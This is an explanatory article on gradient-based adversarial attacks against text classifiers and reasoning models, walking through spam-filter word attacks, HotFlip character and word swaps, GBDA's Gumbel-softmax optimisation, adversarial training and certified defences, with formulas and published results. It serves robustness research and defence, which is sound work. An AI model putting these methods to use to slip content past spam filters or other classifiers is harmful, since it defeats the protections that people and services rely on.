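# Gradient-based adversarial text attacks on classifiers and reasoning models

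## How text classifiers and reasoning models turn text into an answer

A gradient-based adversarial text attack rewrites a text so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The attacker differentiates the model's error with respect to the input text and uses the derivative to choose which letter or word to change. Researchers developed these attacks on text classifiers, which are programs that assign a passage a label such as "spam", "sports news" or "hostile review". They use the attacks mainly to measure robustness, which is how well a model's accuracy holds up when someone tampers with its input. People now also classify text with reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate working before they answer, but the gradient method suits these models much less well.

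### A sentiment classifier and its gradient

A classifier might label film reviews as positive or negative. Software first cuts the review into tokens, the units the model reads, which may be characters, words or parts of words. Each token becomes a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the vector for "good" has a single 1 and 9,999 zeros. Multiplying that vector by a table of learned numbers picks out one row. This row is the token's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the token internally.

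The Stanford lecture slides *Logistic Regression* list three components of such a classifier besides this representation of the input: a function that produces a probability, a loss to minimise, and an algorithm that minimises it. In the simplest case, every word $v$ has a score $s_v$, computed from its embedding, and the classifier adds up the scores of the words in the review to get a total $z$. The sigmoid function turns this total into the probability that the review is positive, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss $J$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so for a positive review $J = -\ln p$. The loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident and correct, and it grows as the probability of the correct label falls towards zero.

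Suppose that after training, "good" has a score of +2, and "a" and "film" each have a score of 0. The review "a good film" then has $z = 2$, $p = 0.88$ and a loss of 0.13.

Training differentiates the loss with respect to the model's parameters and nudges them downhill. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and differentiates with respect to the input. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a neural network, delivers either derivative, as Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, point out. For this small classifier the derivative with respect to entry $v$ of a one-hot vector is $(p-1)\,s_v$. Every word in the vocabulary gets a value, including the words that do not occur in the review:

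| Word | Score | Gradient entry |
|---|---|---|
| terrific | +3 | −0.36 |
| good | +2 | −0.24 |
| film | 0 | 0 |
| dull | −2 | +0.24 |

Replacing "good" with "dull" turns one entry off and another on, so the gradient predicts that the loss will rise by 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. The true rise is 2.0. The prediction is wrong because the loss is curved and the gradient gives only its slope at the starting point, while changing a word moves the input far from that point. The gradient still ranks the candidate words correctly in this example, but in a deep network it can rank them incorrectly. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) bases a character-swapping attack on this comparison of entries.

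### What counts as adversarial text

Adversarial text is text that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer hasn't changed. Replacing "good" with "dull" doesn't qualify, because it changes the correct answer along with the classifier's. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) write the altered input as $x' = x + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the alteration. The model $f$ labels the original correctly, $f(x) = y$, but mislabels the altered version, $f(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack must also produce one particular wrong label, which adds no requirement when there are only two labels, because only one of them is wrong.

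The plus sign in that formula comes from work on images, where one can add a faint pattern to the pixels. Text cannot be changed this way, because a one-hot vector that moves by a small amount is no longer one-hot, and an embedding that moves slightly usually no longer matches any word. Readers also notice edits to text, and a tiny edit can reverse the meaning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of deleting a negation, whereas altering single pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. Attacks on text therefore typically work under a different limit from attacks on images. According to *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), the edit may be visible as long as it preserves the meaning of the sentence.

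Enforcing that limit is harder. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the constraints that attackers use into four categories and illustrates them with a line of Shakespeare. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" violates semantics. "Shall I compares thee" violates grammaticality. A version full of stray symbols and digits violates overlap, the requirement that the altered text stay close to the original character by character. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but violates non-suspicion, because a reader may guess that it was altered. An edit can also keep the meaning but change the correct label, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" in a task that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English.

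Overlap is the easiest of these to enforce. The attacker sets an edit budget, which is a maximum number of changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues, for instance, let their attack change at most a tenth of a document's characters. But a count treats a harmless synonym and an antonym as equal. To compare meanings, attackers often take the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and reject a swap if the cosine falls below a threshold. This check can fail because embeddings learned from ordinary text place words close together when they occur in similar contexts. "Good" and "bad" often do, so "bad" can be among the nearest neighbours of "good". To avoid this, some attacks use embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

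All of this affects the attack success rate, the figure papers usually report, which is the share of inputs on which an attack achieves its stated goal. The rate is a poor measure of a model's fragility unless the attack's constraints are reported with it. Morris and colleagues examined two synonym-swapping attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, whose developers had reported high success rates. They asked people to rate whether the swaps preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, with 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search procedure but tightened its similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. Its success rate fell from over 80 per cent to under 20. They also found that TextFooler's reported lead over GeneticAttack came from looser constraints, and that GeneticAttack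 had the better search when the constraints were equal.

The attacker's access to the model matters just as much. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Outsiders more often have black-box access, but white-box access allows a more demanding test of the model.

### From spam filters to neural networks

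*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows everything about it. The filter was naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and compares the sum with a threshold. The spammer's best reply is to append the words whose weights most strongly indicate legitimate mail until the sum drops below the threshold. On a collection with 481 spam messages, 94 got past the filter unaltered, and all 481 did with up to 20 added words each. A version of the filter designed to counter this strategy reduced the number to 93, assuming the spammer followed the predicted plan. In such a model, a word's weight is the slope of the score with respect to that word, and it is the same whatever else the message contains. Ranking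 words by weight is therefore already a gradient attack, although the term came later.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked what an attacker could achieve with queries alone. For linear classifiers whose features are the presence or absence of words, they proved that a manageable number of queries is enough to find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested the idea on filters they had trained on Hotmail messages. The attacker changes a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time, stopping when the filter first labels it spam, so the message is barely over the threshold. The attacker then adds dictionary words to this message one by one to find those that make the filter label it legitimate again.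 Adding thirty such words to blocked spam got half of it through. Without any test queries, the attacker needed up to 150 well-chosen words, and words picked at random from a dictionary made a message look more like spam.

Neural networks brought the gradient in by name, and images came first. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

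$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

They explained the shift's effect by addition. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, the shift moves the model's output by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel barely changes. A two-class logistic regression, built like the sentiment classifier above, told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6 per cent error. After the shift, with $\epsilon$ at a quarter of the pixel range, the error was 99 per cent. A sentence has few positions, and each can change only by a whole token, so an attacker can't add up many tiny changes and has to find a few large ones that happen to work.

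Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended gradient-based attacks to text. A recurrent network processes a review word by word, feeding its internal state back into itself at each step. They unrolled this loop into a chain of ordinary layers, which backpropagation can handle, and computed how the output responds to each coordinate of each word's embedding. The ideal new embedding almost never matched an actual word, so they kept only the signs of the desired changes and searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose difference from the original best matched those signs. They replaced words this way, one at a time, until the label flipped. This worked on all 2,000 reviews and changed about 9 words out of 71 on average.

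That result is weaker than it looks because the attack was tested on the reviews used to train the network, where its accuracy was 100 per cent, compared with 78 per cent on unseen reviews. The search also had no constraint on grammar or meaning. In one case it replaced "I" with "Excellent", producing "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Still, this example also worked on a commercial sentiment service, whose verdict changed from negative to positive when Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*. Wang and colleagues credit Papernot's group with the first adversarial attack on text networks, while Zhang and colleagues credit Robin Jia and Percy Liang, whose work on reading comprehension appeared a year later.

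Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained a classifier to give the right label even after they added a small vector to the word embeddings in the direction that most increased the loss. On the IMDB film reviews, one variant of the method cut the error rate from 7.39 to 5.91 per cent. Random noise helped less, because in a space with many dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient and hardly affects the loss. Miyato and his colleagues offered the method only to train better classifiers and disclaimed any use as a defence, since the altered embeddings match no word and an outside attacker could not type them in.

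### Models that write before they answer

A language model is also a classifier, with the whole vocabulary as its set of labels. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ that might come next and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest scores. Suppose that after "The film was" the model gives "good" a probability of 0.5, "dull" 0.3 and "long" 0.2. Sampling means drawing one of the three at random with those probabilities. The program appends the drawn token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. If the program draws "dull", the model's next input includes the word as if a person had typed it, without its probability of 0.3. Because the draws are random, the same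 prompt can lead to quite different texts on different runs. A program can also take the most probable token every time, which removes the randomness but still keeps only one token per step.

The easiest way to make such a model classify a review is to ask whether the review is positive or negative and compare the probabilities of those two words as the next token. Because no token is sampled, these probabilities are a smooth function of the prompt's embeddings. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the right word's probability, and everything said about the gradient of the small sentiment classifier also applies here.

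A reasoning model puts a chain of thought, its intermediate text, between the question and the answer. Developers commonly train it by reinforcement learning: the model produces many attempts at a problem, and training makes the kind of attempt that ended in a correct answer more likely. Asked for the topic of a news item about a football club selling shares, it might write that the item names a club and a league, then that the event is a stock offering, and only then "Business". Anyone who reads just the last word has a topic classifier. Its probability for a label $a$, given an article $x$, is a sum over every chain $c$ that the model could have written:

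$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, c)$$

This sum has too many terms to compute, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{2500}$ possible chains of 500 tokens. One can instead estimate a label's probability by running the model repeatedly and counting how often it gives that label. If 17 out of 20 runs end in "Business", the estimate is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.08, so noise can easily hide the effect of changing one word. Backpropagating from the label doesn't solve this problem, because the gradient does not pass through the sampled tokens.

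The formula also shows that an altered article can change the label either by making different chains likely, through $p(c \mid x)$, or by changing the label that follows a given chain, through $p(a \mid x, c)$. When a chain ends with "so this is business news", the next word is nearly certain whatever the article's exact wording, so an attack must work mainly by changing the chain. The same edit may also succeed on only some runs. An edit that produces the wrong topic in 6 out of 20 runs fails under a majority vote but succeeds if one wrong answer is enough, so the success rate of attacks on a reasoning model depends on the number of runs and the rule for scoring them.

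## The HotFlip attack: choosing a character change from one gradient

HotFlip attacks classifiers that read text one character at a time. An attacker could find the most damaging single-character edit by trial, running the classifier once for every position and every character that could go there. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead estimated the effect of each edit using one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes its gradient. Sometimes one edit is enough to change the predicted label. Their classifier labeled a news item about Soweto's hundredth birthday as World with 57 per cent confidence. After they changed the last letter of "mood" to a capital P, it labeled the item as Sci/Tech with 95 per cent confidence.

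### A swap as a direction

Take a text of $L$ characters over an alphabet $V$. Position $i$ holds a one-hot vector, and backpropagation gives a gradient entry $g_i(c)$ for every character $c$ that could stand there. As in the earlier swap of "good" for "dull", replacing the present character $a$ with $b$ turns one entry off and another on. The swap is therefore a direction $v$ in one-hot space, with −1 at $a$, +1 at $b$ and 0 everywhere else. The slope of the loss along $v$ serves as the estimated gain:

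$$J(x+v) - J(x) \approx \nabla_x J \cdot v = g_i(b) - g_i(a)$$

The attacker computes this difference for every position and every character, which takes only subtractions, and makes the swap with the largest value.

Suppose the gradient entries at one position are −0.4 for the current letter "d", +1.1 for "P" and +0.3 for "k". The estimated increase in loss is 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5 for changing "d" to "P" and 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 for changing it to "k". The 0.4 in both sums is the estimated effect of removing the "d", which was lowering the loss. Because it is the same for both candidates, it matters only when the attacker compares this position with others.

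Now suppose the attacker makes the swap to "P", runs the classifier again and finds that the loss has risen by 0.9, not 1.5. To see where the rest went, imagine moving from "d" to "P" gradually, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. Halfway along, the input is half "d" and half "P". Nobody can type that, but the network can process it, and some later attacks optimise such mixtures directly. The true gain is the average slope over the whole path:

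$$J(x+v) - J(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla_x J(x+tv) \cdot v \; dt$$

HotFlip uses only the slope at $t=0$, which is 1.5. If the slope falls steadily to 0.3 by the time the input reaches "P", the average is 0.9. The first-order estimate would then be 0.6 too high because it ignores the curvature of the loss.

An overestimate doesn't affect the attacker's choice if the candidates are still ranked correctly. If "k" would have gained 0.6, "P" was still the better choice. If "k" would have gained 1.0, the attacker picked the wrong letter and could only have found out by running the classifier on both. Later attacks such as GCG run this check on a shortlist of swaps.

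In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) tested the estimate on a system that translates German into English. They flipped one character in every word of each test sentence and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical order, and the estimates varied less than the true values. They concluded that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits. This evidence is a little indirect, because they compared different sentences, while an attacker has to choose between edits to the same sentence.

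Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the same estimate in a setting closer to the attacker's. They applied it to whole tokens in the language model Gemma 2 2B, searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature. They sampled swaps from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens and recorded which ones improved the prompt. The improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, so rank barely predicted whether a swap would help. But the occasional very good swap tended to be near the top, so the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. The estimate also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

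*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attributes such errors to the distance between the old and new tokens' embeddings, which may be large. Its search for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model cannot repeat back correctly, therefore considers only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. This improves the estimates, but each step explores a smaller part of the embedding space.

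### Insertions and deletions

An insertion or deletion shifts the characters after it, so a single swap can't represent it. The classifier gives each word a fixed number of slots and fills the unused ones with a padding symbol. Turning "past" into "pas!t" therefore takes two swaps, changing "t" to "!" in the fourth slot and padding to "t" in the fifth. Deleting the first letter of "lowered" takes seven, because each of the first six slots receives the next letter and the seventh becomes padding. The estimated gain of the edit is the sum of the estimates for its swaps.

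An edit made of many swaps can get a large estimate just because it adds up more terms. The direction vector for an edit with $N$ swaps has $2N$ entries of −1 or +1, so its length is $\sqrt{2N}$. Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the estimate by this length to put all edits on the same scale. This correction made little difference in the later translation work. Insertions and deletions also take longer to generate than swaps, by a factor equal to the maximum word length.

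### Searching for several edits

Many texts need more than one edit. A greedy attacker makes the best edit, recomputes the gradient on the altered text and repeats. HotFlip can also use beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising altered texts at every step, where $b$ is the beam width. For each of these texts the attacker computes a gradient, scores every possible next edit, and then keeps the $b$ sequences of edits with the highest scores. A sequence of three edits with directions $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ gets the score

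$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} \nabla_x J(x_{k-1}) \cdot v_k$$

Here $x_0$ is the original text, $x_1$ is the text after one edit, and $x_2$ is the text after two. Each term is the estimated gain from one edit, starting from an actual text.

With a budget of $r$ edits, this search needs $O(br)$ forward passes and as many backward passes. An exact search would run the classifier on every possible edit to every text in the beam, which takes $O(brL|V|)$ forward passes. For an item of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of 10 and a budget of 20 edits, this search needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while the exact search needs about 2.8 million forward passes.

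Adding up the estimated gains of successive edits also adds up their errors. In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues got better results by sorting the beam by the true loss of the text so far plus the estimated gain of the next edit. The forward pass has already computed the true loss, so this requires no extra computation.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, note that a search that makes one edit at a time can miss combined effects, such as a double negative, where neither edit looks useful without the other. A wider beam helps only if the first edit scores well enough to stay in it. *White-to-Black* (2019) adds that HotFlip carries nothing over from one text to the next, so every new text requires a full search. To avoid this, it trained a second model on HotFlip's output to produce the edits.

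### Results on AG's News

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on AG's News, a collection of 120,000 training and 7,600 test news items in four topics: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. Their classifier was a CharCNN-LSTM, which builds a vector for each word by sliding filters over its character embeddings. A recurrent network then reads these vectors in order and chooses a topic. To avoid turning a word into another real word, the attacker could make an edit only if the resulting string was not in the vocabulary.

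Using only swaps, the attack succeeded on 98.16 per cent of items in the full test set. A separate run on a tenth of the test set also allowed insertions and deletions, with a beam of 10 and a limit of a tenth of the characters. In that run, the attack changed an average of 4.18 per cent of the characters to get a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.5. When the required confidence was 0.9, beam search still succeeded on more than 90 per cent of items, while greedy search did noticeably worse. About four in five of the edits were swaps.

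To check that the altered items kept their topic, the researchers had crowd workers label 600 items, half of them altered. The classifier had labelled all 600 correctly before the changes, and it mislabelled all 300 altered items afterwards. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49 per cent on clean items and 85.71 per cent on altered ones, so the edits hardly changed what readers took an item to be about. In the terms of Morris and colleagues, the edits preserve semantics but fail on non-suspicion, because anyone who sees "mooP" will notice that something is wrong.

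Changing one character can do so much damage because a character-level classifier computes a new vector for any string, and the vector of a misspelt word can be close to that of an unrelated one. Among the altered words examined, "loral", made from "local", was closest to "moral", and "pas!t" was closest to "pasturing". A word-level classifier instead maps every unfamiliar string to a single "unknown" token.

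Whether gradient-chosen edits do better than random ones depends on the attacker's goal. In the translation study, random edits lowered translation quality nearly as much as gradient-chosen ones when the attacker only wanted to make the translation worse, and some types of random edit lowered it slightly more. The gradient helped when the attacker wanted to remove a particular word from the translation. For German, successful attacks of this kind took an average of 1.9 character changes with the gradient and 6.5 at random. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue from this that attacks with a specific goal are the better test, because almost any edit can break a brittle system.

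### Training on altered text

Adversarial training adds altered texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. HotFlip makes this affordable, because the attacker can take the gradient once and apply all the best swaps at the same time. Ebrahimi and colleagues altered a fifth of the characters of each training text this way. They compared the result with training on random swaps and with the method of Miyato and colleagues, who added noise to the embeddings:

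| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random swaps added | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise on embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip swaps added | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's swaps gave the best figures in both columns, but the attack still succeeded on more than two-thirds of items. The researchers attribute this to training against a weaker attack than the one they tested with. During training, they chose all the swaps from a single gradient, computed before making any of them. At test time, beam search recomputed the gradient after every edit and could find combinations that the classifier had not been trained on.

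The translation study shows how much the choice of test matters. Training took about three times as long as normal and made the system much more robust. Its score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 5.5 to 26.5 on attacked German text and stayed at 31.8 on clean text. But this time the test attack was as simple as the training attack, with every word altered at once. Heavy random noise, which the system had not trained on, still lowered its score to 7.75.

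Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how much HotFlip misses. They restricted the attacker to typos, in which a neighbouring key on the keyboard replaces the right one, so that they could try every combination. This took up to 1.4 million runs for one sentence. Their small convolutional classifiers judged the sentiment of film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and the attacker could make up to three typos:

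| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy under exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| HotFlip swaps added | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

After adversarial training, the classifier was still wrong on three sentences out of four under exhaustive search, although the HotFlip results alone suggested that the training had almost solved the problem. For example, HotFlip missed an edit that changed "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" and flipped the label from negative to positive. On AG's News, with at most two typos, the gap was much smaller, with 85.5 per cent accuracy under HotFlip and 81.6 per cent under exhaustive search.

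The last row of the table comes from a different kind of defence. For each layer of the network, Huang and colleagues computed an interval containing every value that a permitted edit could produce, and they trained the classifier to get the label right even in the worst case within those intervals. This guards against all the permitted typos with a guarantee, but lowers accuracy on clean text by between five and six points. They expected the intervals to loosen in deeper networks. Guarantees are also harder to get when the attacker may insert and delete characters. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, cover those edits for convolutional classifiers. On AG's News, their method certified a correct label for 38.80 per cent of items against one edit and 13.93 per cent against two.

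Researchers still use HotFlip to train and test models. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) apply it to search engines and to reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They train on single HotFlip steps and test with a beam search of width 16 for up to 512 steps. They warn that testing with a smaller attack budget can make a model look more robust than it is.

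Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, used up to five HotFlip swaps to attack a summarisation model in which some layers were constrained to have non-negative weights. They count an attack as successful if it lowers a summary's quality score by more than 10 per cent. With the constraint, the success rate fell from about 69 per cent to about 19 per cent. They attribute this partly to the constraint weakening the gradients that HotFlip follows. Some of the improvement may therefore be gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because the attacker's gradient is uninformative, although other edits would still fool it. A search that doesn't use the gradient, like Huang's, could show how much of the improvement is real.

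### Whole words and parts of words

The same formula works for words if $V$ is the vocabulary instead of the alphabet. Readers can understand a word despite a typo, but a new word may change the meaning of the sentence, so Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted the swaps when they attacked a word-level convolutional classifier trained on the SST film reviews. The two words had to be the same part of speech, and their embeddings had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. The attacker could not replace function words such as "the" or swap one form of a word for another.

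Under these conditions, the attack produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, about 2 per cent of the test sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. Some of the successes are easy to explain. Changing "good" to "terrific" flipped the label of the review "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The swap keeps the reviewer's sarcasm but gives the classifier a more strongly positive word.

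The low figure reflects the conditions as much as the classifier. Huang and colleagues also ran a word-level HotFlip attack on SST, taking synonyms from a paraphrase database, filtering them by part of speech and allowing up to three swaps. Accuracy fell from 84.8 to 71.3 per cent, so the attack broke about 16 per cent of the correctly labelled sentences. Exhaustive search lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 69.8 per cent. Each sentence had at most about 5,000 combinations, so HotFlip had far fewer to miss than it did with typos.

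Most current language models read subword tokens rather than single characters or whole words. Their input has no one-hot entry for an individual letter, and a typo can change how a word is split, replacing one token with several others. HotFlip's character gradient therefore works only on character-level models, as Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. Their attack, Charmer, uses no gradient. It tries a space at each position to see where a change affects the loss most, then tries every character at the 20 most sensitive positions and keeps the edit with the highest loss. Against BERT, a subword model, it succeeded on 98.51 per cent of AG's News items with 3.68 edits on average.

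Defences against Charmer had mixed results. On SST, adversarial training cut the success rate of character attacks from 64.02 to 20.34 per cent, but accuracy on clean text fell by about five points and word-swapping attacks succeeded as often as before. Another defence groups similar spellings before classification. It held Charmer to a 0.96 per cent success rate when the attacker followed five rules, including using only lowercase English letters and leaving the first and last letters of each word unchanged. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped only the lowercase-letter rule, the success rate rose to 98.09 per cent.

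Typos also affect reasoning models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points in its thinking mode. This drop was 1.6 times as large as the drop with reasoning switched off, although the two modes were about equally accurate on clean text. The typos were random, so an attacker who could choose them would presumably do more damage.

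## Attacks that optimise a mixture of tokens: GBDA and its relatives

HotFlip always swaps one real token for another. A second family of attacks works with blends of tokens, like the input that was half "d" and half "P". The attacker adjusts the blends at every position at once by gradient descent, then turns them back into real tokens. The best-known of these attacks is the gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA), which Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021). It targets transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT, GPT-2 and nearly all later language models.

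### Mixing tokens with the Gumbel-softmax

GBDA keeps a table of scores $\Theta$, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities for the token at that position. At the start, the original token at each position scores 12 or 15 and every other token scores 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives the original token a probability of 84 or 99 per cent respectively.

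The attacker wants scores that make texts drawn from the table fool the classifier. Drawing a token blocks the gradient, because a tiny change in a score either leaves the drawn token as it was or replaces it with a different one. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, got around this in two steps. They first used an old trick for drawing at random: add a noise term $g = -\ln(-\ln u)$ to every score, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and take the token with the highest total. This picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. They then replaced "take the highest" with a second softmax, which has a derivative:

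$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/\tau\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{iv}+g_{iv})/\tau\big)}$$

The result is a list of weights that add up to one. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) independently presents the same construction. GBDA multiplies each token's embedding by its weight, adds the products and feeds the sum to the classifier in place of a normal embedding.

Suppose that one position in a film review has only three candidate words:

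| | good | decent | solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Noise in this draw | 0.1 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Weights at temperature 5 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Weights at temperature 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

"Decent" has the highest total in this draw, at 2.4. At the low temperature the classifier receives almost exactly the embedding of "decent", but at the high temperature it receives a blend of all three words' embeddings. Its output for that blend may be unlike its output for any of the three words.

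The drawback of a low temperature is that it makes the gradient erratic. The derivative of a word's weight $w$ with respect to its own score is $w(1-w)/\tau$. For "decent" in this draw, it is 0.05 at temperature 5 and 0.45 at temperature 0.1. If the noise in the next draw is 1.0, 0.0 and −0.3, "good" wins by a clear margin. The derivative for "decent" is then 0.04 at the high temperature and about 0.00000002 at the low one, where the attacker learns almost nothing from the draw. *GSQ* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, proves that the gradient shrinks exponentially as the leading score pulls ahead or the temperature falls. Jang and colleagues dealt with the trade-off by starting at a high temperature and lowering it gradually.

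The starting scores of 12 and 15 are a similar compromise. Much higher scores would make the original token almost certain, and the softmax has almost no slope near a one-hot vector. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports this problem in an analysis that uses GBDA's mixtures without the noise.

### The loss and its two penalties

GBDA minimises the average, over random draws, of a sum of three terms:

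$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[\,\ell(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde\pi)\,\big]$$

The first term is a margin loss. If $\phi_k$ is the classifier's score for label $k$ and $y$ is the correct label, then

$$\ell = \max\big(\phi_y - \max_{k\neq y}\phi_k + \kappa,\; 0\big)$$

If "World" scores 4.0, "Business" scores 2.5 and $\kappa$ is 3, the loss is 4.5. It reaches zero once a wrong label outscores "World" by 3, and after that only the two penalties affect the optimisation. The negative log-probability of the correct label has no threshold at which the attack counts as finished.

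The second term penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the mixtures before it, and the penalty is the model's loss on each token in that position's mixture, averaged using the mixture weights. The language model must split text into the same tokens as the classifier, so Guo and colleagues trained one for their attack on BERT.

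The third term penalises changes in meaning, using BERTScore, which represents each token by a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. For every original token, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the altered text, then averages these similarities, giving rare words more weight. The penalty $\rho$ is one minus this average.

Guo and colleagues illustrated the fluency penalty's effect with a news item about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union. With the penalty, the attack changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and "talks with Turkey" to "talks with Barcelona", and GPT-2's topic label changed from World to Business. Without it, the attack produced strings such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage". The penalty clearly helps with spelling and grammar, but replacing Turkey with Barcelona, a city, would still puzzle readers.

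### Results in 2021

After 100 steps of gradient descent, Guo and colleagues drew one token for each position from the probabilities in the table and ran the classifier on the resulting text. They repeated this up to 100 times, stopping at the first text that the classifier mislabelled. This check is necessary because the optimisation used only mixtures, and some real texts drawn from a good table still fail to fool the classifier.

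They attacked 1,000 texts per task. The table gives the percentage of correct labels before and after the attack:

| Task | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (article topics) | 99.2 → 5.2 | 99.1 → 7.6 | 99.2 → 7.1 |
| AG's News (news topics) | 94.8 → 6.6 | 94.4 → 5.4 | 95.1 → 3.5 |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 97.8 → 2.9 | 96.3 → 3.4 | 97.3 → 4.4 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 93.8 → 7.6 | 87.6 → 0.1 | 93.0 → 1.8 |
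| MNLI (inference) | 81.7 → 2.8 | 76.9 → 5.4 | 84.6 → 5.5 |

In 2021 these were the strongest results against transformer classifiers. BERT-Attack, a leading black-box method, had reduced BERT's accuracy on AG's News to 10.6 per cent. The classifiers date from 2018 and 2019 and are very small by current standards.

The figures probably include some texts whose correct answer changed. MNLI asks whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In one published success, the first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed certain official values, and the second says "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water". GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which looks more or less right for the new sentence. Guo and colleagues cite the swap as evidence that their penalties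 preserve parts of speech. A hard rule would have prevented the swap, but a penalty can always be outweighed by a gain elsewhere in the sum.

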